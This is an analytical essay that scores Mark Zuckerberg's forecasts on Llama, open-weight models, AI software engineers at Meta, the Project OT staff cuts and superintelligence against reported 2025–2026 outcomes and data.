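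The 2024 forecast still counts as missed. It would count as late only if Muse were treated as the continuation of Llama and a Muse model had since taken the lead. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks, but no Muse model has ranked first overall in any of these standings.

### From open models to closed ones

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter was mainly an argument for open weights. He wrote that Llama 3.1 would be a turning point after which "most developers begin to primarily use open source", a sentence Willison also quoted. In April 2025 he mentioned to Patel a prediction that people would use open models more than closed ones that year, and said he thought it was "generally on track to be true".

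This forecast is about AI in general, so Chinese open models count in its favour, but it still failed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models accounted for 11% of large companies' use of language models in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between hundreds of models, also found open models in the minority, with about a third of its traffic by late 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) dates the breakout of open models to the summer of 2026 and says that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

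Zuckerberg's forecast missed even on the measure most favourable to him, which is counting people instead of work. Meta AI, which ran on Llama, alone gave open models a billion monthly users. But Google said in July 2025 that two billion people a month saw the AI summaries in its search results, which come from its closed Gemini models, and ChatGPT adds more users to the closed total. Nobody can count the use of models that people run on their own machines, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap.

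By then Meta was moving away from open weights. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, Zuckerberg warned that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Nine months later, Meta released Muse Spark, its first major language model with closed weights. Muse Wonder is also closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

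Meta returned to open weights three days after launching Muse Wonder, when it released Muse Spark Open, a model from one tier below. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that this is the August model Muse Spark 1.2 under another name. By October Meta had already replaced version 1.2 with 1.3 in its own line-up. The company kept its best models for paying customers and gave away an older one, whereas in 2024 it had released the weights of its largest model.

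Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), claimed a much narrower lead than Zuckerberg had forecast for Llama. Even that lead was brief. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and two days later Raschka ranked it as the best American open-weight model. He used a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Ergo scored 323, a level the best closed models had reached 177 days earlier. The best open-weight model in the world, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was about three months behind the closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

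## The 2025 forecasts of AI engineers and superintelligence

In early 2025 Zuckerberg made three forecasts about AI that writes software, and press coverage often conflated them. They differ in how good the AI has to be and how much of Meta's code it has to write.

On 10 January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on it would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". This forecast only requires such a system to exist. He said it would be expensive to run at first, and that AI engineers would later write much of the code in Meta's apps. At the end of the month, he told investors that Meta would focus on building an agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025).

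On 29 April, at Meta's LlamaCon developer conference, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do "maybe half the development" within a year. He was talking about an AI engineer that Meta was building to improve Llama, so he may have meant only the work on Llama. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had just told him that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. When Nadella asked for Meta's figure, Zuckerberg didn't know it.

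Zuckerberg made the third forecast the same day, in the interview with Patel. He guessed that in 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", meaning the coding and research agents Meta was building to advance Llama. The interview's headline said "most Meta code", which covers far more code. But he also set a higher standard of quality. He excluded autocomplete and described an agent that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and already writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". The forecast window closed on 29 October 2026.

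Zuckerberg's forecast to Patel was for a harder achievement, with a later date, than the mid-level AI engineer he had promised Rogan for 2025, and he did not withdraw the earlier forecast. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code within 12* was therefore wrong to accuse him of moving the goalposts on the grounds that the engineer now seemed due in mid-2026 at the earliest. A company could have such an engineer in December 2025 and still need until the following October before AI wrote most of a project's code, and wrote it better than a very good engineer.

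### Targets and results inside Meta

Business Insider saw internal Meta documents that set targets for coding with AI. One division wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. A manager noted that his group wasn't tracking this.

This target shows what managers wanted, and a division could meet it without using AI for most of its code. For example, if 65 of 100 engineers used AI for 76% of their code and the others never used it, AI would be involved in about 49% of the division's code, assuming each engineer wrote the same amount. That 49% would be AI-assisted code, which includes code an engineer wrote almost entirely while accepting a few suggestions, whereas Zuckerberg's forecasts were about code that AI writes.

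In January 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the output of the heaviest users of AI tools had risen 80% in a year. These are substantial gains, but the figures don't show what share of the code AI wrote.

That same month, Zuckerberg and his senior staff drew up a plan that assumed much larger gains. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes the plan, called Project OT (short for Organisation Transformation). Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with AI agents doing much of the daily work and a smaller staff supervising them. Meta planned two waves of cuts, in May and November.

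Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff, in the first wave on 20 May. Zuckerberg had called off planning for the second the night before. According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), Meta confirmed the project existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas. Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind. Employees were in revolt and some investors doubted the AI spending, so the cancellation alone doesn't prove the agents had failed.

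Meta's internal data are better evidence. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, reports four of the figures that Reuters obtained. Two of them come from a post that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in early June.

| Measure | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
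| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

The first row suggests that AI was writing a lot of code at Meta. If the company's engineers had kept making as many changes by themselves as they had a year earlier, 220 of every 320 changes, or 69%, would be extra, and AI is the obvious source. If they wrote less by hand, AI's share would be higher. This estimate is rough because it counts changes regardless of size and covers only one part of the company's software.

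Users saw much less of a difference, since by the same arithmetic 36 of every 136 features, or 26%, were extra. The number of major incidents grew slightly faster than the number of features, and each incident took about a fifth more staff time to fix. AI may not be responsible for all of that. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling around the time of the May layoffs, and that some of those who left had critical knowledge of their team's systems.

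These figures bear most directly on the LlamaCon forecast, which covered the year to April 2026. Zuckerberg didn't say how to measure "half the development", so the forecast can't be scored. It probably came true at about the right time if the phrase means half the code, but probably didn't if it means half the work of getting a better product to users.

Another reason the Patel forecast is hard to score is that Meta has not published the share of its AI research code that AI writes. AI probably writes most of it, given how much code agents were producing elsewhere in the company, but nobody outside Meta can check whether that code is better than a very good engineer's. The deadline has passed, but the forecast can't be scored unless Meta releases the data.

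### Whose AI engineer?

Much of the AI that Meta's engineers used came from its competitors. The Information reported in 2026 that Meta was trying to stop relying on expensive coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had set strict limits on how its applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. Meta feared that the tools' output would get into the training data for its own models, which is called distillation when done deliberately. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks in case this led to "serious escalations with partner companies".

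Meta had to push its engineers to use its in-house agent, MetaCode. In an internal memo reviewed by The Information, vice president Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to submit at least one code change a week with MetaCode and to correct its mistakes. One change a week is a very low minimum for a tool that is supposed to do an engineer's job. Saba said the corrections had already improved Muse Spark 1.1's coding.

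This matters for what Zuckerberg told Rogan, because he named both Meta and "the other companies", and two weeks later he wrote on Facebook that Meta would build an AI engineer that year. It doesn't count against his LlamaCon and Patel forecasts, in which he said that AI would do the work but didn't say whose AI.

The other companies came close by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model by how long the tasks it can finish would take a skilled person. In November 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. METR also asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 had written and that had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

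Employers expect a mid-level engineer to finish an afternoon's work without someone checking whether it failed, and the agents of 2025 could not be trusted to do that. Zuckerberg's wording was loose, though, and a generous judge could still call them "a sort of mid-level engineer". The agents then improved fast. Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 80% mark had reached three hours by April 2026, a level most forecasters had expected only at the end of the year. The part of the Rogan forecast about the wider field therefore came true a few months late.

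The half of the forecast about Meta missed. The company released its Muse Code agent in beta on 5 August 2026, seven months after the deadline, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) calls it Meta's first coding agent. PYMNTS's *Meta Releases Coding Agent in Beta Amid Pressure to Monetize AI* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the agent "takes on complete software engineering tasks", which describes its purpose but not how often it succeeds. Muse Code may well be as capable as the rival agents of early 2026, and if an independent test showed this, the verdict would change to late.

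### Self-improvement and what slows it

In April 2025, Patel put an argument to Zuckerberg that links the forecasts of automated engineers to those of superintelligence. He said that once AI can do software engineering and AI research, a company could run millions of copies of it. These copies might repeat the advance from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months, and the improved models would then do even better research. Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and gave it as the reason for Meta's large coding effort.

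But Zuckerberg didn't expect a sudden takeoff, because in his view solving one bottleneck in engineering exposes another. A large cluster of chips needs a building, permits, power and networking, and Nvidia needs time to make each new generation of hardware reliable. People also have to learn how to use the systems.

His best example came from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate its experiments on ranking ads. The system studied past experiments and proposed new ones. But the team already had more good ideas than it could test, because computing power was limited and each test needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of users to give a reliable result. So the AI would become useful only when its proposals were better than the best human ones already in the queue. He thought that would happen "pretty quickly".

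Meta's 2026 figures support him on this. Code changes more than tripled while features rose by about a third, as one would expect if writing code had not been the main constraint. Oddly, he then approved planning for Project OT, which depended on agents removing far more of the work than his own account suggested they could.

Three months after the interview, on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, that the improvement was slow but undeniable, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". On the earnings call that day, he gave the example of a team that had adapted Llama 4 into autonomous agents to work on the algorithm that chooses what people see on Facebook. He said this was happening at low volume and that he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's results.

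That is an achievement, but it's a weak case of self-improvement, because improving Facebook's feed doesn't make the agents any better at research. In the loop Patel described, each improvement helps produce the next. A year later, Meta still relied heavily on people to improve its AI. Stan reports that it moved 7,000 employees into AI roles in May 2026, and that producing training data was one of the project's priorities.

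### Superintelligence "in sight"

Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement that superintelligence is "in sight" can't be scored, because it has no deadline and wouldn't be wrong even if superintelligence never arrived. He comes closest to giving a date when he describes the rest of the decade as likely to be decisive for the path the technology takes. That hints at superintelligence by about 2030 but doesn't forecast it.

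Zuckerberg was no more definite that autumn. On the October 2025 earnings call, he said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, but he didn't choose between them. He argued that Meta should build computing capacity early in case the optimists were right, and could use it for its existing business if they were wrong.

Meta's spending suggests that he takes the early dates seriously. Its reported costs and expenses rose 68% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $51.6 billion, while revenue rose 26% and operating income fell 37%. These totals cover the whole company, and heavy spending can show how strongly an executive believes a forecast without guaranteeing that it's true.

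In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". This is his first forecast of superintelligence with even a loose time limit. Most readers would take "few years" to mean three to five, which would put the deadline between 2029 and 2031, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Because he wrote of people using superintelligence, a system that a company kept inside its own laboratory would not fulfil it.

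The strongest evidence in his favour comes from mathematics, where AI already does things that people had tried and failed to do. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

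But superintelligence has to surpass people across most intellectual tasks, and mathematics has an unusual advantage because proofs can be checked. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models messier tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

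On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses matter for self-improvement. For example, an AI researcher with that bias could discard a good idea and build the next model on a poor one. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, so they can't represent all intellectual work, but a superintelligence should have no trouble with them.

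Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly, so Zuckerberg's failed forecasts don't show that he and his peers are mostly hype. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders predicted for six months' time took six to 18 months.

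He was scoring a group, and partly himself, on measures such as benchmarks and company revenue, so the rule doesn't assess Zuckerberg specifically, but it does fit the forecast he made on Rogan. Zuckerberg gave the industry about a year to produce an AI mid-level engineer, and it took a few months longer. If his "next few years" for superintelligence stretches in the same way, it could run well into the 2030s.

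Todd also found that most forecasters had been right about one thing, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Zuckerberg got this wrong in his plan to shrink teams by up to 60% within a year, which assumed that a company could reorganise around AI about as fast as the models improved.
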